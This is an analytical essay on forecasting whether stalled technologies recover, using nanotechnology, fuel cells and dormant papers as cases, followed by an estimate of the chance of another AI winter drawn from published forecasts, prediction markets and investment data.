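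Steady improvement in cost or performance can eventually make customers prefer a product, whatever investors think. Solar panels became so cheap after 2008 that sales soared even as venture capitalists were leaving. Fuel cells for cars also became much cheaper, but drivers bought battery cars instead. A forecaster can therefore conclude little from a falling price without comparing it with the price of the alternative.

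Some stalled fields depend on technology that a larger industry is developing for its own reasons. The trade site No Jitter describes internet telephony as a sound idea whose supporters underestimated how much networks had to improve and what that would cost. Faster networks came anyway because people wanted them for the web and video. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes physics papers that lay dormant for decades until better experimental techniques revived them. It is hard to identify the right obstacle in advance. Schmoch and Thielmann blamed moderate oil prices for holding back fuel-cell cars, but few people bought one even when oil passed $100 a barrel again in 2022.

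Paying users provide money that doesn't depend on investors' confidence. In June 2002, before anyone knew the outcome, the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn correctly judged that internet telephony was leaving the trough because organisations were using it (Fenn, 2002, in *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle*). But AI vendors' sales also grew during the winter of the late 1980s, and the best-known expert-systems firms later disappeared.

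Customers may also be paying less than a service costs to provide. *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, listed Uber and WeWork among the start-ups with the largest losses in history. Uber made its first yearly operating profit in 2023, and WeWork went bankrupt the same year. Both had plenty of customers, so neither their sales nor their losses showed which company would fail.

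A field with no better rival can still meet the demand that first attracted investors. For example, many inherited diseases had no other treatment while gene therapy was out of favour. But rivals can appear during a slump. In 2003, when General Motors cancelled its EV1 battery car, hydrogen seemed to have no serious competitor among clean cars. *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations* (2019) describes how the people steering fuel-cell development later had to adapt as hopes for battery cars rose. Rivals can also lose their lead, as happened when neural networks recovered after other learning methods had beaten them at many tasks around 2000.

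### The nanotechnology forecast of 2012

Nanotechnology deals with materials and devices measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Particles that small have a lot of surface for their volume, so they can react with other substances or conduct electricity in unusual ways.

Schmoch and Thielmann counted nanotechnology patent applications using a narrow class for core techniques, a broader code that added particular uses, and a still broader keyword search. All three counts had recently fallen. Applications dropped in chemistry, biotechnology and optics but kept growing in electronics. They dropped in the United States and Japan, levelled off in Germany, and rose in the rest of the world.

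This looked like the end of the first boom in a double-boom cycle. Schmoch and Thielmann then had to decide whether rival technologies were replacing nanotechnology or whether it was only pausing. They gave three reasons for expecting a short pause:

- **Research was still growing.** In a typical double boom, publications stagnate when patents fall. Nanotechnology papers were still increasing by 9% a year, though growth had reached 22% at its fastest, between 2001 and 2002.
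- **Governments were still paying.** Public support was rising worldwide and moving towards practical problems such as energy.
- **Demand looked strong.** Consultancies disagreed about the size of the market, but all expected it to grow substantially from the early 2010s.

Schmoch and Thielmann also listed serious obstacles. Scientists did not understand many of the effects, manufacturers could not make large quantities cheaply, and nobody knew enough about the health risks. They expected demand and public money to overcome these obstacles sooner than in other fields. In the paper's summary they predicted "a second steep growth", but in the conclusions they were more cautious and said mainly that the drop would probably be shallower and shorter than usual. They gave no date or number in either section.

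A reader at the time could have noticed weaknesses in the argument. The demand was largely a forecast. One consultancy put actual sales of new nanomaterials at $1.4 billion in 2010, while the most optimistic estimate for all products containing nanotechnology was nearly $3 trillion by 2015, about 5% of the world economy. The first two reasons also overlapped, because Schmoch and Thielmann credited the growth in papers to public funding. Their latest patent figures were for 2009, when a recession reduced applications in many fields.

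### What happened next

The gap between booms was about ten years in robots and immobilised enzymes, so a short pause in nanotechnology should have ended well before 2020.

WIPO, the UN agency that handles international patent applications, published the most recent patent counts in its *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) and a figure for 2009 in an earlier report. StatNano, a website that collects nanotechnology statistics, has a broader European patent count (*Nanotechnology published patent applications in EPO*) and a count of articles (*Top 10 Countries by Nanotechnology Publications in 2024*, 2025).

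| Measure | Around the time of the forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| International applications in micro-structural and nano-technology | about 580 in 2009 | 373 in 2025 |
| Nanotechnology applications published by the European Patent Office | 5,446 in 2011 | 4,979 in 2015 |
| Growth in nanotechnology articles | 9% a year from 2008 | about 4% in 2024 |

The first measure fell by more than a third while international applications across all fields grew by more than half. WIPO may have changed the definition between the two reports, but the forecast could be right only if that change concealed a great deal of growth. But applications in this class grew by 21% in 2012, according to JD Supra, so anyone who checked the forecast after a year would probably have called it a success.

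In the European count, the dip that worried Schmoch and Thielmann is hardly visible. Applications fell from 3,864 in 2008 to 3,773 in 2009, then rose by 44% in two years. They levelled off after 2011, so the steep rise was already over when the forecast appeared. The series ends in 2015, so it can't show whether another rise came later.

European nanotechnology patent grants kept rising until 2019, with a jump of 42% in 2016 (StatNano's *Nanotechnology Patents* (2023)). That jump came mostly from the European Patent Office working faster, since it granted about 40% more patents in all fields that year. American inventors' nanotechnology patent families (groups of applications for the same invention) fell from 273 in 2015 to 167 in 2019, according to *United States - Number of IP5 Patent Families in Nanotechnology*, though the counts for the last years may be incomplete.

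Nanotechnology research has kept growing, but more slowly. Scientists published about 230,000 articles in 2022 and more than 256,000 in 2024, 46% of the latter from China, according to StatNano's *Nanotechnology Publications*. The market is harder to judge. *Facts and Figures on Materials Science and Nanotechnology Progress and Investment* (Talebian, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2021) reports surging numbers of commercial products and rising revenue, but also that the field's growth still depends heavily on government funding.

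Schmoch and Thielmann correctly predicted that nanotechnology would not collapse, but the more useful part of their forecast, a short pause followed by a second steep rise, was probably wrong. The growth in papers correctly indicated that the field would survive, but it did not mean that patents would boom again.

### The trouble with the label

Nanotechnology may have stagnated less than it seems if much of the work now goes by other names. Chipmakers build transistors with parts only a few nanometres across, and several COVID-19 vaccines carry their RNA in fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide, but people call these products semiconductors and vaccines rather than nanotechnology. WIPO's figures fit this explanation. Between 2021 and 2025, patent applications in its nanotechnology class fell by 15%, while they rose by 14% in semiconductors, 17% in surface technology and coatings, and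 29% in materials and metallurgy. Those fields could also have grown for unrelated reasons, so the figures don't prove that inventors relabelled their work.

A patent search can also miss a revival if its keywords leave out newer terms. The keyword list that Schmoch and Thielmann used dates from 2001, with some later updates. It includes fullerenes and nanotubes but not graphene, the sheet of carbon one atom thick that physicists isolated in 2004. Their search would find a graphene patent only if the patent also contained a term on the list.

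Even one organisation's figures can conflict. StatNano counts about 25,000 European nanotechnology patent applications from 2002 to 2021, but its older method gives about 52,000 for 2002 to 2015 alone. It also reports about 35,000 European patents granted since 2001. Grants can't outnumber applications, so these counts must use different definitions. Official statisticians have also had doubts, and the OECD's *Nanotechnology indicators* (2023) links to a 2018 proposal to revise the definition.

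Patent citations can help trace a technology's growth even when later work no longer carries its name. A researcher could take nanotechnology patents from before 2009 and find the later patents that cite them, in any patent class. If such patents multiplied in chips, batteries and medicines, the second boom happened under other names. Even so, a forecast of a larger nanotechnology budget would have been wrong.

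### Fuel cells after the hype

The innovation researchers Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard studied what happens to a technology after the excitement ends, using the case of stationary fuel cells, which supply buildings with electricity and heat. Press coverage peaked in 2001, when the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed 120 articles on fuel cells. Expectations then fell sharply, but research and development continued largely as before.

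Ruef and Markard offer two explanations for why work on fuel cells continued after the hype faded. People expected less of fuel cells but still believed in the broader goals the technology was meant to serve, so the work still seemed justified. The hype had also created lasting arrangements, such as regular conferences, and turned some of the early promises into requirements for developers. The European Union set aside €2.8 billion for two hydrogen and fuel-cell projects between 2005 and 2015, after the excitement had passed.

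Other research on the same period supports the second explanation. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) found that disappointment over hydrogen did the most harm where high hopes had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) found that organisations varied in how strongly they reacted.

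Research can continue after media coverage fades, so media silence is a poor sign of failure. But continuing research is also weak evidence of recovery if it depends on a ten-year commitment signed during the boom. The work may stop when the commitment ends. H2-international's *Megatrend looming after 15 years of getting by* recalls that leading fuel-cell companies struggled with the cost of developing products and tried to serve too many markets at once. Data centres began buying stationary fuel cells in large numbers only in the 2020s, so a forecaster who saw the steady research of 2003 and expected a quick recovery would have been about two decades early.

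### Papers that slept for decades

Individual scientific papers provide far more cases than whole fields. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, examined the citations of 22 million papers to find those that attracted little notice for years and then became popular. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to those in its most-cited year, then added up how far the yearly counts fell below the line, giving more weight to years with few citations. The resulting score is higher for papers with longer quiet periods and higher later peaks.

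| Paper | Published | Woke |
|---|---|---|
| Freundlich on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 |
| Hummers and Offeman on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 |
| Turkevich and colleagues on colloidal gold | 1951 | 1997 |
| Pearson on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 |
| Wilson on inference and the law of succession | 1927 | 1999 |

These five are among the 15 highest scorers. Nanotechnology probably revived interest in some of them. Colloidal gold consists of tiny gold particles, and chemists use the method of Hummers and Offeman to make graphene, which physicists had isolated three years before interest in that paper revived. Researchers in other disciplines were largely responsible for the revival of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80% of which received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. This supports looking outside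 a depressed field for signs of revival, but it doesn't identify which fields to watch.

The score also can't identify a paper that is about to wake, because calculating the score requires knowing the paper's later peak in citations. Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping papers and ordinary ones. They also found no way to predict when interest would return, according to *Like Sleeping Beauty, some research lies dormant for decades, study finds* (2015). Filippo Radicchi, one of the researchers, told Nature (2015) that a paper without citations after ten years would probably never get any.

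Medical research papers give a base rate for late recognition. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research*, looked for papers that averaged no more than one citation a year for five years and at least five a year for the next five. They found 5,247, compared with nearly 4.3 million that had the same slow start but no such rise, a rate of about one in 800. Late recognition was even rarer after a longer quiet period. Among papers published from 1998 to 2002, 1,568 were recognized after five quiet years and only 194 after ten.

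*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that the length of a paper's sleep matters less when the paper still attracts a few citations. If fields behave similarly, ten years with some activity would be less worrying than ten years with none.

The rate of one in 800 for papers can't serve as a base rate for technologies. A paper can sit in a library for a century with almost no loss, while a neglected field loses its laboratories and experienced people. But a field also contains thousands of papers, and the revival of only one might be enough to restart it. The rate does show that a period of neglect alone is no reason to expect a comeback, even though the famous comebacks all followed one.

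### Testing the signs without hindsight

All five signs come from cases whose outcomes were already known. Historians write about researchers who persisted through a successful field's bad years, and seldom about those who persisted in a field that failed. A sign can therefore appear in most recoveries and still be nearly useless for predicting one, as in this hypothetical example of 100 fields in a slump.

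| | Recovered | Did not recover | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research continued | 24 | 49 | 33% |
| Research fell too | 6 | 21 | 22% |
| All fields | 30 | 70 | 30% |

Research continued in 80% of the fields that recovered and 70% of those that didn't, so seeing research continue should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of recovery only from 30% to 33%. If research stops, the estimate should fall to 22%. The gap between 33% and 22% could easily be due to chance, and confirming it would take about 500 fields.

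The same problem affects a promising sign that Van Raan and Winnink found in the medical data, where average citations rose slightly before they surged. That average covers only papers whose citations did surge, and some of the 4.3 million others may have had similar small increases without a later surge.

A proper test would start with fields whose outcome nobody knows yet. Hydrogen cars, gene therapy, home 3D printers and nanotechnology would all qualify today. For each field, the researchers would record:

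- how far funding has fallen after inflation, and which search terms and alternative names define the field;
- how many people are publishing or building prototypes, and how much of their money comes from commitments made before the fall;
- the price and performance of the product and of its strongest rival, and how quickly each is improving;
- sales to customers who pay the full cost, leaving out subsidies and forecasts;
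- the main obstacle, who is working on it, and what would count as removing it;
- the chance of recovery within five, ten and twenty years, estimated once from the base rate alone and once with the signs.

Anyone testing these signs would also have to define recovery and publish the entries before the results are known. Two people should rate each field independently, because a sign is too vague to use if they often disagree about whether it is present. The signs help if estimates that use them have better Brier scores than the base rate alone.

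The first results would take at least five years. Using old lists, such as the technologies that Fenn placed in the trough in 2002, would be quicker but less reliable, because raters may remember what happened.

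## How likely is another AI winter?

Based on AI's own record, the chance that a winter begins within five years is roughly one in six. Published forecasts of a winter or crash range from 4% to more than 90%, largely because the forecasters were predicting different things. Conditions in 2026 are safer than in the mid-1980s in some ways and riskier in others, so they justify only a small change to the historical estimate. A temporary halving of AI investment, or one that leaves research intact, is considerably more likely than a true winter.

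### The warning of 1984

Drew McDermott gave his warning while introducing a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" at the main American AI conference. At the time, start-ups were multiplying, and anyone with a few months of experience in AI could find a well-paid job. He spoke of "deep unease" that inflated expectations would end in disaster, and sketched a worst case for the next five years.

| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
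|---|---|
| DARPA's Strategic Computing programme collapses because its vehicles don't work | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 and turned to high-performance computing |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project fails and the government leaves computing at once | The project's goals faded, but only in the 1990s |
| Every start-up fails | Many did, but the four best known were still in business in 1993 |
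| All the large companies lose interest | Many found the systems too costly to maintain, but Digital still had 59 staff on its own in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | American spending on AI research was still above $200 million a year in the early 1990s |
| Researchers rename their projects | They did |

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by the end of the decade the disaster McDermott described was taking place "just as described". That is generous, since several parts of the scenario happened late or only in part. But McDermott was right about the direction, the approximate date and most of the causes, at a time when nearly everyone around him was expanding. He gave no probability and called his worst case unlikely, so nobody can score him as a forecaster.

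### Later warnings

Later warnings have been less accurate. In May 2018 the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski said that an AI winter was well on its way, but corporate investment kept rising until 2021. William Eden's prediction, which Grunewald answered in March 2023, looked more accurate at first because investment fell by about a fifth that year, but investment had nearly tripled by 2025.

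Some apparent warnings were not forecasts. In *Another AI winter*, a discussion from about December 2019, readers argued over Robin Hanson's proposed question about possible cuts at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One thought he had implied a chance of at least 50%, and another was happy to bet against it. Hanson explained that he had only suggested a topic that people could check within a year, not predicted cuts.

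Bloomberg's *Wall Street Sees AI Bubble Coming* (December 2025) described growing doubts among investors after Nvidia's shares fell and Oracle's plunged on news of its mounting spending. Over the following months, the largest technology companies raised their spending plans by more than half. AI shares did fall sharply in autumn 2026, but an investor who had expected the companies to cut back soon was wrong for most of a year.

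An early attempt to forecast an AI winter was *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* (Anthony, 2018), a question posted on the forecasting site Metaculus in June 2018 about the index's value at the end of 2021. The 79 forecasters expected −0.632, and the result was −0.5. Investment rose strongly over those years, so the negative values probably meant that there was no winter. The error of 0.132 is on a scale invented for this one question, so it can't be converted into a probability, and it is weak evidence of how well the same people would forecast a fall in funding.

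### Forecasts with probabilities

Grunewald gave a 5% chance that yearly investment would halve by 2030, which is still several years away. Over the roughly seven years from his essay, that is about 0.7% a year, compared with the 2.9% implied by two winters in 70 years. He thought the most likely causes would be that larger models stopped improving, that they could not handle unfamiliar problems, or that companies ran out of good data. None of these has stopped progress yet.

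At the other extreme, Remmelt (2024), an author on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* at least an 80% chance that AI investment would fall greatly and AI shares would crash within five years, with both slumps lasting at least three months. He later raised this estimate above 90%, returned it to 80%, and then cut it to 40% because technology leaders had gained influence over the American government faster than he expected. In 2025 he raised it in steps to 70%.

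His reasons included OpenAI's losses, low-priced competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Microsoft's cancellation of some data centre plans. He also thought OpenAI had failed to build anything worth calling GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Microsoft plans to spend about $170 billion in 2026, so two of those reasons are now much weaker. Publishing revisions is good practice, but his forecast moved from 90% to 40% and back up to 70% within a year or so, which shows that the evidence did little to constrain it.

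"A large reduction" is also hard to score. Before looking for someone to bet with, Remmelt, in *If there turns out not to be an AI crash*, asked whether a crash should mean a 40% slump in venture capital, a 30% slump in subscriptions, or data centre companies that couldn't pay their debts. The eventual bet, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, used revenue. Remmelt would win $25,000 if at least two of three things happened by the end of 2026, and would otherwise pay $5,000:

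- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

The bet's stakes implied a 1 in 6 (about 17%) chance of a crash in the AI market. Remmelt put the chance at about 25%, and Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader, put it at about 4%. By early 2026, a reader of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* had worked out that Remmelt could no longer win. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, and both companies had already passed their thresholds for 2026. On the Brier score, where lower is better, Remmelt's estimate scores 0.125 and Abramovitch's 0.003.

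One bet is weak evidence about who forecasts better, and this one tested an unusual kind of crash. Remmelt thought investors would probably pull back while most customers kept paying, in which case he would have lost the bet despite being right about the slump.

Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, offers a contract on whether the AI bubble will burst by the end of 2026. For the bubble to count as burst, Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* requires that "at least three of the following events have occurred within 90 days". According to the copy of the terms in Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?*, the events include a 50% fall in Nvidia's shares from their record, a 40% fall in a fund of chip shares, the bankruptcy of OpenAI or Anthropic, the sale of OpenAI, and a rental price of $1 or less for Nvidia's H100 chip. A 50% fall in the shares of certain other hardware companies also counts.

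Polymarket put the chance of the AI bubble bursting in 2026 at 24% in May and 12% in August. By 10 October it was 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). The drop overstates how much calmer traders had become, because less of the year remained. If the monthly risk had stayed the same from May, the chance would still have fallen to about 9%.

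Prediction markets can also fail to anticipate a fall in share prices. *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Polymarket traders had been right about the direction of Nvidia's shares nearly 79% of the time, across hundreds of markets, before they missed the October fall.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Deadline | Chance | Result so far |
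|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald, 2023 | Yearly AI investment falls by at least half | 2030 | 5% | Open |
| Remmelt, 2025 revision | Large fall in investment and crash in shares, each lasting three months | August 2029 | 70% | Open |
| Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025 | Two of three revenue figures collapse | End of 2026 | 25% and 4% | Did not happen |
| *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, September 2025 | People intentionally bring about a winter | Before 2031 | 24% | Open |
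| 24/7 Wall St., October 2026 | Three of Polymarket's listed events | End of 2026 | 6% | Open |

Grunewald's 5% and Remmelt's 70% are estimates for different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. If investment fell by a third for six months while AI shares crashed, Remmelt's forecast would come true without a winter as Grunewald defines it. Neither the fall in investment nor the share crash would be a winter by itself.

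The 24% estimate for a deliberate winter is harder to reconcile with Grunewald's figure, because that estimate covers only one cause. It comes from Manifold, where people bet play money and have little reason to correct odds on a question that won't be settled for years. Still, although Grunewald treated restrictive laws as a possible cause, he wrote before American voters began rejecting data centres.

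Late in 2025, Metaculus forecasters also expected total yearly investment in AI companies to reach $1.89 trillion in 2032, at 2021 prices, nearly four times what Stanford's series recorded for 2025. This forecast doesn't rule out a winter, because investment could halve in 2028 and still reach a new record in 2032.

### The share falls of 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and what it would earn. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. The Philadelphia index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. In early December the Nasdaq was still near its 5 November level.

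Falls of this size in chip shares are common. The same index lost more than 40% in 2022 and more than a third between July 2024 and April 2025. The first fall came during a downturn in AI investment, but investment more than doubled in the year after the second. A forecaster who sharply raised their estimate of the chance of a winter after each fall would have been misled at least once.

Companies have not cut their spending plans as share prices have fallen. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending this year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, the four plan to spend as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this spending is for AI, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

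Private investors seemed just as willing around the time of the November fall. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, traders saw a roughly 90% chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market. They had bet only about $320,000, so the estimate is rough.

These figures can't show that funding is safe, because spending can keep rising after share prices fall. British railway construction peaked two years after railway shares did. The 2026 budgets were set before the fall, so the 2027 budgets are the first that could reflect it.

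### The 1980s boom and the present one

| | Mid-1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | DARPA, government programmes in Japan and Europe, corporate AI groups, venture capitalists | A few very large technology companies and private investors |
| Revenue | About $80 million a year for four leading vendors, 1988–1993 | $13.1 billion for OpenAI alone in 2025 |
| Users | Companies that could employ specialists | More than a billion people |
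| Technical progress | Programs could not learn, and large sets of rules were hard to maintain | Rapid, and faster than in 2024 |
| Debt | A minor part of the story | Long leases and rising borrowing |
| Main dependence | Government programmes and a few large companies | A few cloud companies and AI laboratories |

The 1980s boom depended heavily on governments that feared Japan. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, called for a kind of space shuttle programme for knowledge systems. Britain launched its Alvey project and Europe its ESPRIT programme. That money could disappear if political priorities changed or the Japanese threat faded. Most of today's largest backers have other profitable businesses, which should make their funding steadier. But a company can cut a budget faster than a legislature can, and four chief executives now control the kind of spending that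 agencies in several countries once controlled.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas in laboratories, won their inventors Turing Awards, and were sold in the 1980s by start-ups close to universities. Relational databases became standard, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful companies. Expert systems did not become standard, because they needed scarce specialists to maintain them.

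Chatbots look more like databases in this respect, since anyone can use one by typing an ordinary sentence. But many companies still struggle to turn AI trials into savings across the whole business, according to a McKinsey survey cited in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026). That is closer to what happened with expert systems, which also impressed people in demonstrations before disappointing managers.

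Revenue is the clearest difference. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, was $20 billion at the end of 2025 and $25 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $14 billion over the same two months. But losses are also larger, even relative to sales. The four expert-systems vendors lost about 22 cents per dollar of sales between 1988 and 1993, while OpenAI lost about $1.35 in 2024. A fast-growing company can afford such losses for as long as investors will cover them.

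Progress has also been much faster than in the years before the expert-systems industry collapsed. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has now reached up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks.

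Past winters followed broken promises, so it also matters whether AI is doing what people expected of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's forecasts with the results. On tests related to AI research, the median forecast was mostly right. But the respondents were largely young AI professionals, and investors may have expected something different. Models could keep meeting technical forecasts but produce profits too late for the people who paid for the data centres.

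Debt and long commitments make the present boom riskier than the last one. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports Bloomberg's total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which includes equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than their businesses bring in. These commitments make a sudden stop less likely, because the companies must pay much of the money even if they change their minds. They could also make a later fall in spending deeper, since a company with too many leases has little reason to sign new ones for years.

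### Is it a bubble?

Wang and Chen reviewed the main ways of detecting a bubble and weighed published evidence on each layer of the AI industry, from chips and data centres to models and applications. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the strongest support for chipmakers and large cloud companies, which have real sales, and the most risk in private companies that build large models, applications with thin profits, and speculative data centres.

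They propose combining five kinds of evidence:

1. Work out how much each company really depends on AI, since many only mention it in their marketing.
2. Estimate what its future profits are worth and compare that with its price.
3. Test whether prices are growing explosively, meaning that each rise feeds a larger one.
4. Check whether publicity and share sales are growing faster than earnings.
5. Ask whether investment in equipment can pay for itself.

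Wang and Chen haven't yet run these tests on AI companies. They based their conclusion on their judgement of earlier research and company results, so the study provides a good list of questions but not five independent confirmations of its answer.

The last test is the most useful for forecasting a winter. Each year, revenue has to cover the equipment's cost divided by its useful life, plus running costs and a return for investors. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion in AI-related capital spending for 2026. As a rough calculation, if the equipment lasts five years and investors want 10% a year, the 2026 purchases alone must bring in about $230 billion a year ($153 billion to recover the cost and $77 billion for investors), before electricity and staff costs. If the equipment lasts only three years, the figure is about $330 billion.

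In February, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $39 billion a year. Comparing that with spending on AI chips and buildings exaggerates the gap, because cloud companies, advertisers and software firms also make money from AI, and buildings last longer than chips. Revenue is growing very quickly, but it has to keep doing so for several years, and companies are buying the equipment before they know whether it will.

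Wang and Chen also warn that some of the demand may be circular. For example, a chipmaker invests in an AI laboratory, which uses the money to rent computers that contain the chipmaker's chips. Customers may also order twice during a shortage and cancel later. Nvidia earned $75.2 billion from data centres in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. This shows that Nvidia's customers are paying for its products, but not whether those customers will be paid by their own customers.

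A more hopeful study did not find Gartner's trough of disillusionment in generative AI. According to Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?*, Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez collected figures on venture capital, new companies, website visits, Google searches and news coverage. News coverage went up and down, but the overall trend was strong growth. Website visits dipped in mid-2023, partly, the researchers suspect, because universities were on holiday. Venture investment in generative AI grew even while overall venture funding slowed.

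The study is good evidence that Gartner placed generative AI in the trough too early, at least if the trough means falling interest and investment. It is much weaker evidence about what happens next, because these indicators show whether a downturn has begun and usually peak just before one. In 1986, the same kinds of figures would have shown record conference attendance, new expert-systems companies every week and plenty of funding, only a year or two before the collapse.

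### How far to move from the historical rate

The dates of AI's past winters gave a 16% chance of another within five years, or 13% to 19% with the winter years left out. A forecaster can start from that estimate and ask how much more likely the present evidence would be if a winter were coming than if one were not.

The first reason for a higher estimate is that AI companies depend heavily on one another. If AI revenue disappoints in 2027 and one of the large cloud companies cuts its budget, Nvidia's sales would fall and it would have less to invest in its customers. AI laboratories would find it harder to raise money and would rent fewer computers, which would reduce the cloud companies' revenue and give the other cloud companies a reason to cut too. The cuts could also slow research, because much of the leading work now takes place inside these companies. Universities could carry on with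 computer science during the dot-com bust while start-ups closed, but they can't afford to train the largest AI models.

One reason to doubt that another winter is coming is that people already find the technology useful and pay for it. The proportion of American homes with a radio kept growing through the Depression, although RCA's stock had collapsed. AI models would not get worse if investment fell, and cheaper computing after a bust would help the surviving companies, as unused fibre-optic cable did after 2000. Half of the investment recorded in 2025 would still be $291 billion, which is more than in any of the three years before it and enough that research could continue on a large scale. For a true winter, funding would have to stay low for years even though the technology kept improving.

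Rough guesses at the strength of these arguments show how far they could move the 16% estimate. Suppose the revenue and technical progress of 2026 are half as likely if a winter is coming as if it isn't, while the heavy spending, circular demand and falling shares are one and a half times to twice as likely. Together, these adjustments would put the estimate at 13% to 16%. Lowering it to 5% would take evidence almost four times as likely without a winter as with one. Raising it to 70% would take evidence about twelve times as likely before a winter as without one, and no evidence so far is that strong. The falling shares and the doubts about spending shouldn't count as separate warnings, since the doubts helped to cause the fall. An estimate between 10% and 20% therefore seems reasonable for a true winter beginning by the end of 2031.

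The chance that yearly investment only halves, as in Grunewald's definition, is higher. Stanford's series covers the 12 years from 2013 to 2025. The fall that ended in 2023 was nearly a halving after inflation. If it counts as one, the formula used for winters gives a 41% chance of another within five years, and if it doesn't, 16%. About 30% is a sensible compromise. Recent growth is a reason not to go much lower, because investment rose so fast in 2025 that a return to its 2024 level would be a fall of 57%.

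A halving could appear in the data without any real decline in funding. The Stanford series leaves out publicly traded companies, and a few AI laboratories attract much of the private money. Once Anthropic and its rivals go public, the money they raise may disappear from the series.

The capital budgets for 2027 will be the first strong test of whether another AI winter is likely. If the largest companies cut them and AI laboratories also struggle to raise money, a forecaster should raise the estimated chance of a winter well above 20%, especially if the number of researchers and new projects also starts to fall. If the budgets grow again and revenue keeps pace with the cost of the equipment, the forecaster should give almost no weight to the 2026 fall in share prices.
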